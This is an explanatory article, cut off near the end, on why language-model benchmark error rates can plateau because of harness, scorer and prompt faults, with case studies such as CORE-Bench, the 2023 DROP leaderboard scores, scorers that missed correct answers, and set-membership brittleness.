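# Apparent floors in language model error rates caused by prompt setup

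## What an error floor is and where it can come from

An error floor is a level below which language models' measured error rate does not fall, even as the questions get easier or the models get stronger. A model that fails 3% of university exam questions may have reached the limit of what it knows. But if it also fails 3% of primary-school sums, and a much stronger model fails 3% of the same sums, difficulty does not explain the errors. The models may share a real weakness, or the test may have a fault. A floor caused by a fault in the test is called apparent.

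The question comes up often because scores on benchmarks, the field's standard test sets, tend to plateau. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, describe the usual pattern. Models start below 50% on a new benchmark, improve, and level off, often around 90–95%. Researchers then attribute the remaining errors to mistakes in the test, usually without checking, and move on to a harder one.

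### How a test score comes about

A test is a list of items, each a question or a task. A program called the harness inserts each item into a template, a fixed text that might tell the model to solve the problem and put the answer on the last line. The harness sends the completed prompt to the model and collects the reply. A scorer then marks the reply correct or wrong. The scorer may be a few lines of code that compare two strings, a second language model, or a person. The error rate is the number of replies marked wrong divided by the number of items.

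The prompt setup is everything the evaluator fixes around the question: the instructions and their order, any worked examples or earlier turns of conversation, the answer format, and the output limit, which is the largest number of tokens (word pieces) the model may write. Terms vary between sources. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, uses "task" for item and "grader" for scorer. It calls each attempt at a task a "trial", since the same model can pass an item on one run and fail it on the next.

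Most of a benchmark's setup has nothing to do with the ability under test. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks and treated each as a task and a metric that together stand for some phenomenon. For GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer the problems, and the metric is an exact match with the official answer. Of the benchmarks in the review, 81.3% use exact matching at least in part, and 21.1% require output formats that can themselves be hard for a model. Neither choice is a mistake, but an exact-match scorer can mark a good answer wrong because its form is unexpected, and the final percentage doesn't separate these cases from bad answers.

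An error floor differs from the "floor effect" in statistics, where scores bunch at the lowest value a scale can record. If preschool children took an intelligence test written for adults, for example, their scores would bunch at the bottom and could no longer be used to tell the children apart. A common rule of thumb puts the cutoff for a floor effect at 15% of respondents with the lowest possible score. *Psychometric Evaluation of the Persian Version of Adult Food Preferences Questionnaire (FPQ-Adult)* applies this rule and uses the same cutoff for ceiling effects at the top of the scale. With an error floor, measured error rates stay above zero even though a rate of zero is possible.

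### The arithmetic

Suppose that a share *a* of the items comes out wrong whatever the model replies, and that the model's true error rate on the remaining items is *e*. The measured error rate *m* is then

*m* = *a* + (1 − *a*)*e*

If *a* = 3%, a model with a true error rate of 10% has a measured rate of 0.03 + 0.97 × 0.10, or 12.7%. At a true rate of 1%, the measured rate is 3.97%, and even a perfect model has a measured rate of 3%.

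| True error rate *e* | Measured error rate *m* | Share of recorded errors that come from the broken items |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51.5% | 6% |
| 10% | 12.7% | 24% |
| 1% | 3.97% | 76% |
| 0.1% | 3.10% | 97% |
| 0% | 3% | 100% |

For a weak model, the broken items hardly matter, adding only 1.5 points to a true error rate of 50%. At a true rate of 1%, they make the measured rate roughly four times the true one. They also make differences between models look smaller. When the true rate falls tenfold, from 10% to 1%, the measured rate falls about threefold. When the true rate falls tenfold again, to 0.1%, the measured rate falls only from 3.97% to 3.10%, which most readers of a results table would take for a plateau.

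Anyone who knows *a* can calculate *e* from the measured rate *m*, since *e* = (*m* − *a*)/(1 − *a*). But a small error in *a* can greatly change the estimate of *e*. With a measured rate of 3.97%, an auditor who puts *a* at 3% concludes that the model fails 1% of sound items, while one who puts it at 2% concludes that the model fails 2%.

The floor *a* is also not the same as the share of flawed items, because a flawed item adds to the floor only when a reasonable answer differs from the official one. Vendrow and colleagues reviewed 300 GSM8K questions and removed 26 of them, nearly 9%, as contradictory, ambiguous or otherwise flawed. The models they tested had averaged only 10.1 errors on the full 300, so they must have given the official answer to many of the flawed questions.

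### The lapse rate

Researchers who study human perception have long worked with the same problem. In a typical experiment an observer has to say which of two displays contained a faint pattern, and the experimenter varies the contrast. The share of correct answers rises with contrast along an S-shaped curve, the psychometric function. Even when the pattern is glaringly obvious, though, people now and then blink or press the wrong button. Wichmann and Hill (2000), in *The psychometric function I*, write the curve as

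ψ(*x*) = γ + (1 − γ − λ)*F*(*x*)

Here *x* is the strength of the stimulus, and *F* rises from 0 to 1 and describes the perceptual mechanism the experimenter wants to study. The guess rate γ sets the bottom of the curve. With two options, for example, an observer who sees nothing is still right half the time. The lapse rate λ is the rate at which observers answer wrongly "regardless of stimulus intensity", and it sets the top of the curve at 1 − λ. In tests generally, it is the error rate that remains on items well within a subject's ability. Leaving λ out can distort the rest of the fitted curve.

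For a language model, *x* is how easy an item is. A multiple-choice test with four options has γ = 0.25. With free-form answers, γ is close to zero and the error rate is 1 − (1 − λ)*F*, which equals λ + (1 − λ)(1 − *F*). This is the mixture formula with λ in place of *a* and 1 − *F* in place of *e*.

An error floor can understate how often the underlying failure occurs, because some guesses are correct. *Four Theorems on the Psychometric Function* treats a lapse in a two-choice task as a trial on which the observer guesses and is right half the time, so an observer whose attention fails on 6% of trials makes errors on only 3% of the easiest ones. Similarly, if a harness lost the question text on 4% of four-option items, a strong model's error rate would rise by about three percentage points, because the model would guess correctly on about a quarter of those items.

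The two formulas describe the same curve but different kinds of failure. In the mixture formula, particular items fail every time. In the lapse formula, any item can fail with a small probability. Telling them apart requires running the test more than once, to see whether the same 3% of items fail again or a different 3% do. Anthropic advises that when a frontier model fails a task in all of many trials, the task is most likely broken. This is a rule of thumb from practice, and a model with a consistent weakness on that task would produce the same pattern.

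Measuring λ requires many easy trials. According to the documentation of the Palamedes Toolbox, a software package for fitting these curves, data with few or no trials near the top of the curve contain almost no information about the lapse rate. Wichmann and Hill add that a fit to such data can return a misleadingly large λ for an observer who performs well. A small sample can also miss the floor. If the true floor is 3%, a set of 100 very easy items will show no errors about one time in twenty.

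A high lapse rate, λ, does not by itself show why an observer lapses, so the cause has to come from other evidence. Wichmann and Hill take a λ above 0.06 as a sign, in most ordinary experiments, that the experiment was run badly or that the observer needs encouragement or replacing, but later work points to other causes. In *Lapses in perceptual decisions reflect exploration*, Pisupati, Chartarifsky-Lynn and colleagues (2021) had rats judge the rate of a train of clicks, flashes or both. The rats lapsed on 6% of trials with both signals, 17% with flashes alone and 21% with clicks alone, whereas slips in carrying out the choice should have been equally common in every condition. Further experiments also counted against inattention, and the explanation that fitted best was that uncertain rats sometimes try the less promising option to find out what reward it gives. *Deficits in the pitch sensitivity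 of cochlear-implanted children speaking English or Mandarin* let λ run as high as 60%, because some listeners could not do the task even with the largest pitch difference, and read it as a limit on the best performance a listener could reach.

### Setup, item or model

A floor in a language model's error rate can come from the setup, the test items or the model itself. The setup can cause errors through the wording of the instructions, the answer format, the output limit, or a scorer that misjudges good replies. An item can be faulty because its official answer is wrong, it contradicts itself, or it leaves out something the solver needs. Anthropic gives an example from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, in which a task asked for a script without saying where to save it, but the tests looked for the script at one particular path. The model itself is the source when it fails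 items that are sound, clear and correctly scored.

Errors of this last sort are easy to find. In one item from the cleaned benchmarks of Vendrow and colleagues, someone stirs coffee with a pen, which turns out badly "because it got full of ink", and the model must say what "it" refers to. Most of the models they tested, all current in January 2025, got this wrong.

The share of errors caused by faulty items varies widely between benchmarks. When Vendrow and colleagues compared errors before and after cleaning, faulty items accounted for 93% of the errors on SingleEq and 77% on SVAMP, both collections of simple arithmetic word problems. The figure was 48% on GSM8K, 5% on the high-school mathematics questions of MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, and zero on two sets of program-generated logic puzzles. Much of this variation follows from the arithmetic above. The MMLU questions were harder,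 so real failures far outnumbered the errors caused by the two bad questions among 270. The team inspected only items that at least one model had got wrong, so they would have missed a flawed question on which every model matched the official answer. After the cleaning, almost every model still made real mistakes on almost every benchmark.

All three origins appeared together in CORE-Bench, a benchmark in which an AI agent has to reproduce the results of published papers from their code and data. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, a December 2025 post from the team that runs the benchmark's public leaderboard, describes the case. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 had scored 42% with the team's standard scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and runs it step by step. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, ran the same model in the company's own scaffold,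 Claude Code, and got 78%. The team then regraded eight tasks by hand, some because the scoring was too strict and others because the instructions were ambiguous, and dropped a task that had become impossible because its dataset was no longer online. These changes raised the score to 95%. Of the original 58% error rate, the change of scaffold removed about 36 percentage points and the repairs to scoring and items removed 17. The remaining 5 points came from two tasks that the agent genuinely failed.

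Nobody had noticed the grading faults when the best agents scored around 20%. The mixture formula partly explains this, since a few false errors are hard to spot among many true ones. But the team also found that Opus 4.5 often solved tasks by a correct method that the graders had not allowed for, which weaker agents had rarely done. *a* is a constant in the formula, but here it grew with the model's ability, so an audit of weak models' replies would have set it too low.

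On the *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard, the older Claude Opus 4.1 scores 51% with the standard scaffold and 42% with Claude Code, while its successor does better with Claude Code. The 36 points from the scaffold are therefore not just an artifact of a broken scaffold, which would have held both models back. The team is unsure of the cause but guesses that Anthropic may have tuned its newer models to work with Claude Code, or that detailed instructions that helped weaker models may hinder stronger ones. On either guess, the errors come from the combination of model and setup and cannot correctly be assigned to one alone.

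Wording can do the same on a much smaller scale. Vendrow and colleagues found that three models (Gemini 1.5 Flash, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral Small) gave the first event more than 85% of the time when asked which of two events happened second. In one reply, Gemini 1.5 Pro worked out the order correctly and then named the wrong event. Other models had no trouble with the phrase. The error is real, since the question is plain English with one right answer, but whether a test reveals it depends on how the questions happen to be worded.

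Research on perception has a close parallel. In *Trial-history biases in evidence accumulation can give rise to apparent lapses*, Gupta, DePasquale and colleagues (2024) studied 152 rats whose choices depended partly on what had been rewarded in earlier trials. In their model, each such choice follows a rule and still responds to the evidence, but when averaged over many trials, the errors look like random slips that no amount of evidence would prevent. On average, about 17% of the rats' lapses varied with the history of earlier trials. Gupta and colleagues call errors that arise this way "apparent lapses". Unlike an apparent floor, which comes from the measurement, an apparent lapse is something the animal really did.

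Whether a prompt-dependent error is genuine depends on what the test is said to measure. Bean and colleagues recommend that benchmark builders test formatting and instruction-following separately from the target skill, and allow retries, so that the two kinds of failure are not combined in one score. If a model does a sum correctly but garbles the structured format around it, the error is a formatting failure, and it becomes an artifact when someone reports it as a failure of arithmetic.

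## Correct answers that the scorer could not read

A scorer can miss so many correct answers that a competent model scores below chance. Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) describe such a case from their own harness in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*. They tested five small open-weight models on the same 500 questions from ARC-Challenge, a set of grade-school science questions with four options each, using five prompts. Under the four prompts that elicited an immediate answer, the models' average accuracy was 0.796. Under the fifth, which told the model to think step by step and "give the letter of the correct answer on the last line", the average fell to 0.142.

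Throughout, the scorer marked a reply correct only if the reply or its last non-empty line began with the letter of the right option. If the right option was B, a bare "B" passed, as did a page of reasoning that ended with "B" on its own line. Most of the replies that included reasoning took neither form.

An ARC-Challenge question used as an example in *Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) shows how a scorer can miss a correct answer. Anna ran 100 metres in 20 seconds, and the model has to pick her average speed. The correct option is B, 5 m/s, and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B ended its reply with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s." Karmakar and Chatterjee's scorer would look for B as the first character of a reply like this or of its last line. Reasoned replies tend to open with "The", "Let" or "First", and the last line here begins with T. The scorer would therefore find no B in either place and mark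 the answer wrong, even though the letter is on the last line, as the prompt asked.

Karmakar and Chatterjee had kept the replies, so they could try two ways of recovering the answers without asking the questions again. In the first, a program searched each reply for phrases such as "Final answer: B" or "the correct answer is B". If it found none, it looked for a single option letter in the last 150 characters. The average rose to 0.755. In the second, they fed each reply back to the model that had written it, added the words "Final answer:", and let the model write only A, B, C or D. This gave an average of 0.808, slightly higher than with the ordinary prompts.

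| Model | Ordinary prompts | Reasoning prompt, original scorer | Pattern search | Forced letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.751 | 0.098 | 0.712 | 0.732 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.842 | 0.180 | 0.848 | 0.862 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.705 | 0.198 | 0.758 | 0.786 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.783 | 0.128 | 0.748 | 0.766 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.897 | 0.104 | 0.710 | 0.896 |
| Mean | 0.796 | 0.142 | 0.755 | 0.808 |

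The pattern search does not change the replies, so the rise from 0.142 to 0.755 comes entirely from scoring. If 0.755 is the true accuracy, then *a* in the mixture formula, the share lost to the test itself, was about 81%.

The forced letter is new output, so it is weaker evidence of what the original replies contained. A model that ran out of room before answering gets a second chance, and a model with no idea would still be right a quarter of the time. The difference shows up in Qwen-2.5-7B, where some replies broke down into "B. B. B." or hit the 256-token output limit, and the pattern search then picked up a stray letter. Karmakar and Chatterjee attribute its lower repaired score, 0.710 against 0.896, to the fragility of pattern matching. That is fair if the test is meant to measure knowledge of science, but a user who got "B. B. B." in reply to a question might well call it a failure.

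They also tried a third rule, which searches the lines of a reply, from last to first, for an option letter standing alone. On the same replies it gave scores between 0.472 and 0.712. These were 6% to 43% lower than the rule's scores for the ordinary prompts, depending on the model, compared with falls of 72% to 88% under the original scorer. The third rule also raised the lowest of the five ordinary-prompt scores from 0.705 to 0.734, so the original scorer probably missed a few correct answers there too.

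The clearest warning was that all five models had scored below chance. A model that knows no science should still get about 125 of 500 four-option questions right by guessing, but Llama-3.2-3B got 49. Either something steers the model away from the right option, or the scorer is failing to read its correct answers. Vendrow and colleagues found an example of the first problem, in which models named the first event when asked for the second and did far worse than a coin toss. But those models were misreading one particular phrase, and it is hard to think of a misreading that would spoil 500 assorted science questions. A score below chance is therefore a good reason to read some of the replies. The scorer can also miss correct answers when scores are above chance, as it did under the third rule, where every model scored above 0.25.

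### The DROP scores of 2023

Karmakar and Chatterjee present the defect in their scorer as their own and do not claim that anyone else uses that scorer. But related faults have appeared in a public ranking. In the autumn of 2023 Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, added a benchmark called DROP (Discrete Reasoning Over Paragraphs) to its leaderboard. In DROP, the model reads a passage and has to count, sort or calculate something from it. Replies are scored by F1, which measures how much their words overlap with those of the official answer.

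Hugging Face's post *Open LLM Leaderboard* reports that the overwhelming majority of models scored below 10 out of 100 on DROP, though a few did much better. For most models, a good average on the leaderboard's other tests did not come with a good DROP score.

One problem was that the harness cut off a model's output at the first full stop, so a model about to write 12.25 got only as far as 12. No model got credit for any decimal answer.

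When the answer was a whole number, the reply often ran on too long, because it ended only at the first full stop. The better models copied the pattern of the worked examples in the prompt, so they gave the answer, left a blank line, and began inventing the next passage. The extra words lowered the F1 score. The scorer also rewrote the official answer 10 as "10.0", but it rewrote a number in the reply only if an ordinary space followed it. A 10 followed by a line break stayed as "10", failed to match "10.0", and scored zero. A user found an example on the first question, where Mistral 7B correctly answered 10 and then made up a passage about a basketball team. The user reported this in the Hugging Face thread *NEW! OpenLLMLeaderboard 2023 fall update* (2023). According to a reply there dated 30 November, the staff had found other problems as well.

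Hugging Face re-scored the stored replies after cutting each one at its first line break. The new scores agreed well with the other benchmarks, which suggests that the scoring caused most of the strange pattern. But re-scoring could not recover digits that the models had been stopped from writing. In 10% of cases, the official answer was a decimal and the reply had started correctly before the harness cut it off. Counting other replies that might have been cut short or misread, Hugging Face estimated that it would have to rerun more than half of the examples. The last full update of the leaderboard had taken eight years of GPU time, so Hugging Face withdrew DROP instead. The harness had followed the benchmark's official code very closely and had copied its faults.

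### Misread replies and unread replies

In both of these cases the scores were low enough to look wrong. A scorer that always finds an answer, but sometimes the wrong one, is harder to catch. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned models from three companies to reason in Greek and compared them with the originals. They prompted the models to end with a line of the form "The answer is" followed by a letter, but their scorer scanned the whole reply and took the last option it found. So if a model chose B and then explained why C and D were wrong, the scorer recorded D.

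The scorer's failure to read some correct answers counted against whichever model explained itself more. On one set of questions, it gave the fine-tuned model a false lead of 29.8 percentage points. The lead disappeared when Kirouane and Petrocheilos had the scorer read the requested line first. A significance test would have made the false lead more convincing, because it was 18 standard errors wide.

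They later found that the same code could not read Greek numbers. Greek uses a point to separate thousands and a comma for decimals, but the scorer read a correct answer of 114.200 as 114.2 and marked it wrong. It also read 3,5 as 35, which could make a wrong answer look right. On the mathematics questions, the fault caused five of one model's 1,100 answers to be wrongly marked as errors, lowering its score by less than half a percentage point. None of the study's conclusions depended on it. But for a model that truly fails 1% of the items, the same five answers would make up nearly a third of its recorded errors.

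Repeating an experiment does not protect against a fault that every run shares. Kirouane and Petrocheilos tested twelve fine-tuned models, and all of them seemed to have lost some common sense, with scores falling by 3 percentage points on average. When they asked 300 of the questions again and requested only a letter, the loss became a gain of 1.7 points. The letter-only format can also distort scores. On logic puzzles with three possible answers, it lowered the score of one of the original models to 29.6%, below the chance level of 33%.

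A direct check on a scorer is to count the replies it cannot read. Bhowmik, Islam and colleagues (2025), in *Script Fragmentation and Format*, do this for ten open models on English benchmarks and their Bengali translations. Their exact-match scorer accepts a reply only if it begins with the expected answer. Alongside accuracy they report a response error rate, the share of replies that do not begin with any of the valid options:

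response error rate = replies that begin with no valid option / all replies

Accuracy under such a scorer is at most one minus the response error rate. On the English version of OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, Mistral 7B had a response error rate of 0.914, so it could score at most 0.086. It scored 0.048. When a second language model judged whether each reply meant the same as the official answer, Mistral 7B scored 0.678. Bhowmik and colleagues had concluded in an earlier draft that the model was consistently weak in both languages, but they withdrew that conclusion after looking at the response error rates.

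DeepSeek-R1 70B, a model trained to reason before it answers, had the highest English score in the group according to the judge (0.935) but the second lowest by exact match (0.458). About half of its English replies did not begin with an option. Of those that did, roughly nine in ten were correct, which is much closer to the judge's score than to the exact-match score. As with the graders in CORE-Bench, the scoring error grew with the model's ability. If stronger models also wrote longer replies, this scorer could show a flat or even rising error rate while their answers improved.

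Unreadable replies can also reverse a comparison. DeepSeek-R1 70B followed the format more often in Bengali than in English, so it scored 18 points higher in Bengali under exact match. Under the judge, it scored 6 points higher in English. For the three models with response error rates below 0.05 in both languages, the gap between languages differed by no more than 0.05 between the two scoring methods.

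Kirouane and Petrocheilos similarly track the share of replies without the requested answer line, which they call the fallback rate. One of their fine-tuned models, built on OpenAI's Gpt-OSS, scored 56.2 with a fallback rate of 70%, and they describe that score as "almost entirely a format floor". On the mathematics questions, it was right 74.6% of the time overall and 92.2% of the time when it wrote the line. The second figure may overstate the model's accuracy, since it could be more likely to finish properly on questions it finds easy. When they trained one model three times, changing only the random seed, the fallback rates were 10%, 41% and 3%, and the run with 41% had the lowest accuracy, by more than seven points.

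A high rate of unreadable replies shows that a score is unreliable, but not how many of those replies were correct. The rate also excludes replies from which the scorer extracted the wrong answer letter. Every reply that Kirouane and Petrocheilos's first scorer misread would have counted as readable.

### How much of prompt sensitivity is scoring

If scorers miss correct answers whenever the format of a reply changes, they may also explain part of prompt sensitivity, the tendency of a model's score to change when the prompt is reworded. For example, changing the option labels from letters to numbers reversed the ranking of four open models on ARC-Challenge. Earlier studies mostly treated prompt sensitivity as a weakness of the models, but Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of it comes from rigid scoring.

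They had OpenAI's GPT-4o paraphrase the original prompts into 12 templates, ran seven models on six benchmarks, and compared two scoring methods. On the multiple-choice benchmarks, the rigid method was log-likelihood scoring, in which the evaluator takes the option the model assigns the highest probability as its answer, and the model doesn't write a reply. In the other method, the model wrote a reply, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash judged whether it matched the official answer.

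The gap between the methods was very large for some models. On ARC-Challenge, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 ranged from 0.25 to 0.90 across the templates under log-likelihood scoring, with a standard deviation of 0.28. With the judge, its mean accuracy was 0.90 and the standard deviation was 0.005. The rankings of the four open models also became more consistent. The average rank correlation between templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92, where 1 would mean that every template put the models in the same order.

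However, one of these methods uses the model's probabilities before it has written anything, while the other scores a finished reply. Gemma-2 may really have been poor at putting its probability on the right option straight after an unfamiliar template, which would be a minor weakness in the model. So the two repairs on ARC-Challenge showed that a scorer had overlooked correct replies, but the multiple-choice results can't show this.

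The benchmarks with written answers allow a cleaner comparison, and they support Hua and colleagues. On NarrativeQA, which asks about stories, the rigid scorer counted shared words, so "Fifty years" got only half marks against "50 years". The rank correlation rose from 0.59 to 0.87 when a language model judged the answers instead. On the mathematics benchmark MATH, the rule-based scorer could simplify expressions and check whether two were equivalent, and it did as well as the language model, with a correlation of 0.96 for each.

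Hua and colleagues also had three students mark one model's replies to 50 questions per benchmark, with one reply for each of 12 templates. All 12 replies got the same verdict on 73% of the questions, which they take as further evidence that wording hardly matters. The figure was only 52% on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, so even with human marking, at least one template changed whether the answer was right on nearly half of those questions. A stable average can hide this, because gains on some questions cancel losses on others. Real sensitivity also remains in Karmakar and Chatterjee's data, where moving the instruction away from a short text lowered accuracy on simple classification by up to 0.47.

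In Hua and colleagues' check, the language model judge agreed almost perfectly with the students on four of the six benchmarks. Agreement was weakest on NarrativeQA, with a kappa of 0.67 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance), but the students agreed with one another hardly any better, at 0.69. Bhowmik and colleagues found a worse failure on the English version of HellaSwag, where the model picks the best continuation of a passage. Seven of their models scored between 0.58 and 0.91 by exact match, but the judge gave all seven between 0.35 and 0.42. Most of these models had hardly any unreadable replies. Bhowmik and colleagues suspect that the judge did not accept a bare label as equivalent to the full text of the ending.

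Wrong answers scored as correct are more worrying for anyone studying a floor, because they hide real failures. In *Right Answer, Wrong Score*, Molfese, Moroni and colleagues (2025) compared human annotations of 1,000 replies with the results of pattern matching and xFinder, a pair of language models that other researchers had trained to extract the chosen option from a reply. When the prompt fixed the answer format, agreement with the annotators was 97.9 (kappa times 100) for pattern matching and 98.4 for xFinder's larger model. When the prompt asked for reasoning first, the figures fell to 84.3 and 89.7, although agreement among the annotators was still 97.0.

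Many of xFinder's mistakes involved replies that had no single answer. One reply said that most Venus figurines come from Europe and then concluded "Answer: B. Africa". The annotators marked such replies invalid, but xFinder gave them a letter. Molfese and colleagues then built 1,000 replies whose conclusion contradicted their reasoning, and the larger xFinder model flagged only 1.9% of them. It also tended to solve the question itself. When replies were written to avoid committing to any option, it still often supplied a letter, and on ARC-Challenge between 82% and 90% of those letters were correct, so the tested model would have got credit for answers it never gave.

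Requiring a fixed answer format makes replies easier to read, but it can change the answers. In one of Molfese and colleagues' examples, a model allowed to reason freely about what a desert is like ended with "The most probable answer may be C". This was correct, but the pattern matcher found no answer in the reply. When the prompt required "Answer:" followed by a letter, the matcher could extract the answer, but the model chose D. Across eight models on a corrected version of MMLU, accuracy based on answers extracted by xFinder was about two points lower with the fixed format than with free reasoning.

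### Understated baselines in reinforcement learning

Scoring faults can produce apparent progress as well as apparent floors. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, developers train a model on problems whose answers a program can check, and reward it for correct ones. They then compare its test scores with those of the base model, the version before this training. If the scorer misses many of the base model's correct answers, training can raise the score just by teaching the model to write answers in the place the scorer checks.

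In their essay *Incorrect baseline evaluations call into question recent LLM-RL claims*, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu (2025) raised this objection to seven widely shared papers. They found that most of the papers' starting scores were much too low compared with those reported by the models' developers or independent evaluators. In several cases, the trained model scored lower than the base model did when measured properly. The likely causes they list include answer formats, poor parsing of replies, output limits and sampling settings.

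Their first case is *Spurious Rewards*, which reported that Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved by 28.8 points on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, when rewarded for correct answers, and by 21.4 points when rewarded at random. It put the model's accuracy before training at about 49%, but other groups had measured about 64%. If the scores after training are right, a start of 64% would cut the gain from correct rewards to roughly 14 points and the gain from random ones to about 6.

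That "if" is a weakness. In the comments under the essay, one reader pointed out that a better harness might have added 15 points to the trained models too, which would leave the gains unchanged. Testing both versions with the same method would have shown whether it did. The essay's writers agreed that this would be ideal, but said that, as far as they knew, the papers had not released the trained models. The reader concluded that the papers had given too little evidence for their claims, which is a milder criticism than calling the claims false.

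Lyu later ran the missing comparison on available models, generating replies from base models and their trained successors. Lyu scored the same replies with scorers from public code and with a new scorer that accepted a clearly stated answer anywhere in the text. On the question about Anna, the trained version of Qwen2.5-7B also chose B, but wrote it inside a mathematical typesetting command for drawing a box, which two of the public scorers require. On 500 ARC-Challenge questions, the measured gain from training was 30.6 points with those two scorers and 9.8 with the new one. It was 1.0 with a public scorer that also looked for letters outside the box, while another, which expected a line beginning "Answer:", showed a loss of 1.8.

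Across four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models and three multiple-choice benchmarks outside mathematics, the average gain was 22.5 points with the public scorers and 4.0 with the new scorer. Lyu attributes 82% of the larger gain to answer format. The figure was 77% when language models, rather than the new scorer, read a sample of the replies. These results do not correct published ones, because Lyu wrote the prompts and chose which scorers to use on each benchmark.

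They also do not settle the argument over MATH-500. Both the base models and the trained ones put nearly all their readable math answers in the box, and the scorers that read only the box showed almost no false gain. But Lyu's prompts for Qwen2.5-Math-7B always asked for the box, so with a different prompt the scorer might still have missed some of the base model's answers. For a larger pair of models, with 32 billion parameters and a different training recipe, the share of the gain due to format was only 2%, give or take about 20 points. That base model already boxed nearly every answer when the prompt asked it to.

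## Simple questions whose error rate depends on the text around them

The error rate on an easy question can depend on how the prompt is written, even when the scorer reads every reply correctly. In *On the Brittleness of LLMs*, Hergert, Berend and colleagues (2025) asked seven language models whether a short list contained a given word, using more than 60 million versions of the question. On average, 1.4% of the replies were wrong, but some wordings produced no errors.

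### Set membership

Hergert and colleagues built 22 sets of four elements. Ten are complete categories, such as the card suits, the compass directions and the houses of Hogwarts. They counted a set as complete only if every model could name any missing element from the other three, in any order. Of the remaining twelve sets, three hold related words (cat, horse, deer, bear), three unrelated words (candy, amethyst, belt, pond), three related numbers (100, 200, 300, 400) and three unrelated numbers.

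Each question was whether a set included a particular element. In some questions it did, such as Spades among the four suits. In others, the element had been removed, leaving three. For the 16 sets whose elements belong together, there were also questions about an outsider, such as East among three of the suits. With the elements in every possible order, this made 3,024 questions.

Each question appeared in 2,880 templates. The 960 prose templates varied in the order of the set and the question, the use of "set" or "list", the word for an element, and the punctuation of the list. In the other 1,920, the model had to work out the result of a few lines of Python. Half of these used Python's built-in membership test, and half used a loop that compared the elements one by one. Every prompt began with "Answer with a single word."

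The scorer searched each reply for "yes" or "true" and for "no" or "false", and counted the reply as wrong if it found both kinds or neither. This happened in only 0.14% of replies, almost all to prose prompts, so about nine in ten recorded errors were clear answers that were wrong.

| Model | Error rate | Wrong "yes" for a removed element | Wrong "yes" for an outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5.33% | 5.72% | 4.36% |
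| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.53% | 1.54% | 0.59% |
| Mistral-24B | 1.49% | 0.02% | 0.00% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.004% |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 1.17% | 0.59% | 0.19% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.53% | 0.03% | 0.04% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.54% | 0.07% | 0.08% |

The Llama models' error rate falls tenfold from the 3-billion-parameter model to the 8-billion one, then stays at about 0.53% for models almost nine times larger. This apparent floor looks like a coincidence, because the models made different kinds of errors. Given how many questions there were of each kind, about 65% of the 8B model's errors were wrong "yes" answers, compared with about 2% for Llama-3.1-70B. Nearly all of the larger model's errors were elements it failed to find in the list, or replies without a clear verdict. A broken item would have caused the same kind of error in both models. Hergert and colleagues also found that, for most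 pairs of models, there was little overlap in the prompts they got wrong. The main exception was the two 70B Llama models.

With a few of the templates, all seven models answered all 3,024 questions correctly, so every error in the table disappears under at least one other wording. One of these templates lists each element of the set in quotation marks and then asks whether the set includes a certain "character sequence". Another defines a small Python function and stores its result in a variable. Luck does not explain these perfect scores, because at the average error rate a template would have produced nearly 300 errors in its 21,168 replies.

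Smaller changes of wording were less dependable. No template that put the set and the question into a single prose sentence was perfect for all seven models. One, which asked whether the set included "the string North" and listed the elements unquoted in square brackets, was not perfect for any model. Hergert and colleagues also estimated how much each feature of the wording contributed to accuracy, and the most important feature was different for each model whose single-sentence results they show. Some models did better with the set first and others with the question first. In the Python prompts, building the set by splitting a string of words lowered accuracy for every model except the smallest Llama, for which it mattered little. So a rewording that removes one model's errors may leave another's in place or add to them.

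Changing only the order of the elements can also change an answer. Llama-3.3-70B correctly said that the set (Hearts, Clubs, Spades) does not contain East, but got it wrong when Spades came before Clubs. For a few percent of questions, at least one order led to a wrong answer. Hergert and colleagues note that this is well above the overall error rate, and infer that many sets have an order that causes failure. Part of the difference arises because a question about four elements has 24 orders, and so 24 chances to fail. If each reply failed independently 0.5% of the time, roughly 6% of questions would fail in at least one order. The order does affect individual answers, since nothing else in the prompt changed and the models always chose the most likely next token. But the figures don't show that some orders are generally harder than others.

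Whether the words are related also affects error rates, though not always in the same direction. Five of the seven models wrongly said "yes" more often for a removed element than for an outsider, while the rates were about equal for the two 70B Llama models. Apparently, a model that can supply the missing suit sometimes reports it as present. The comparison is not perfectly matched, because the questions about removed elements also covered the six sets of unrelated elements. In the single-sentence prose prompts, every model tended to make fewer errors on related words than on unrelated ones. In the simpler Python prompts with numbers, most models did worse on the related sets.

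An evaluator with only one template could easily have misread these errors, because the models always chose the most likely token and so would have failed the same questions on every rerun, as happens with broken items. Hergert and colleagues conclude that language models lack a "crisp and robust set concept". The templates with perfect scores show that all seven models could answer the questions, so the evidence is mainly against "robust". The models date from January 2025 or earlier and had to answer in one word, so their error rates are weak evidence about newer models or models that can reason first.

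### Stating the task and the allowed answers

The set-membership prompts asked a complete question and requested a one-word answer. Many studies of prompt sensitivity use prompts that do neither. *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification* (Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues, 2026) tested how much of that sensitivity disappears when the prompt states the task and the allowed answers.

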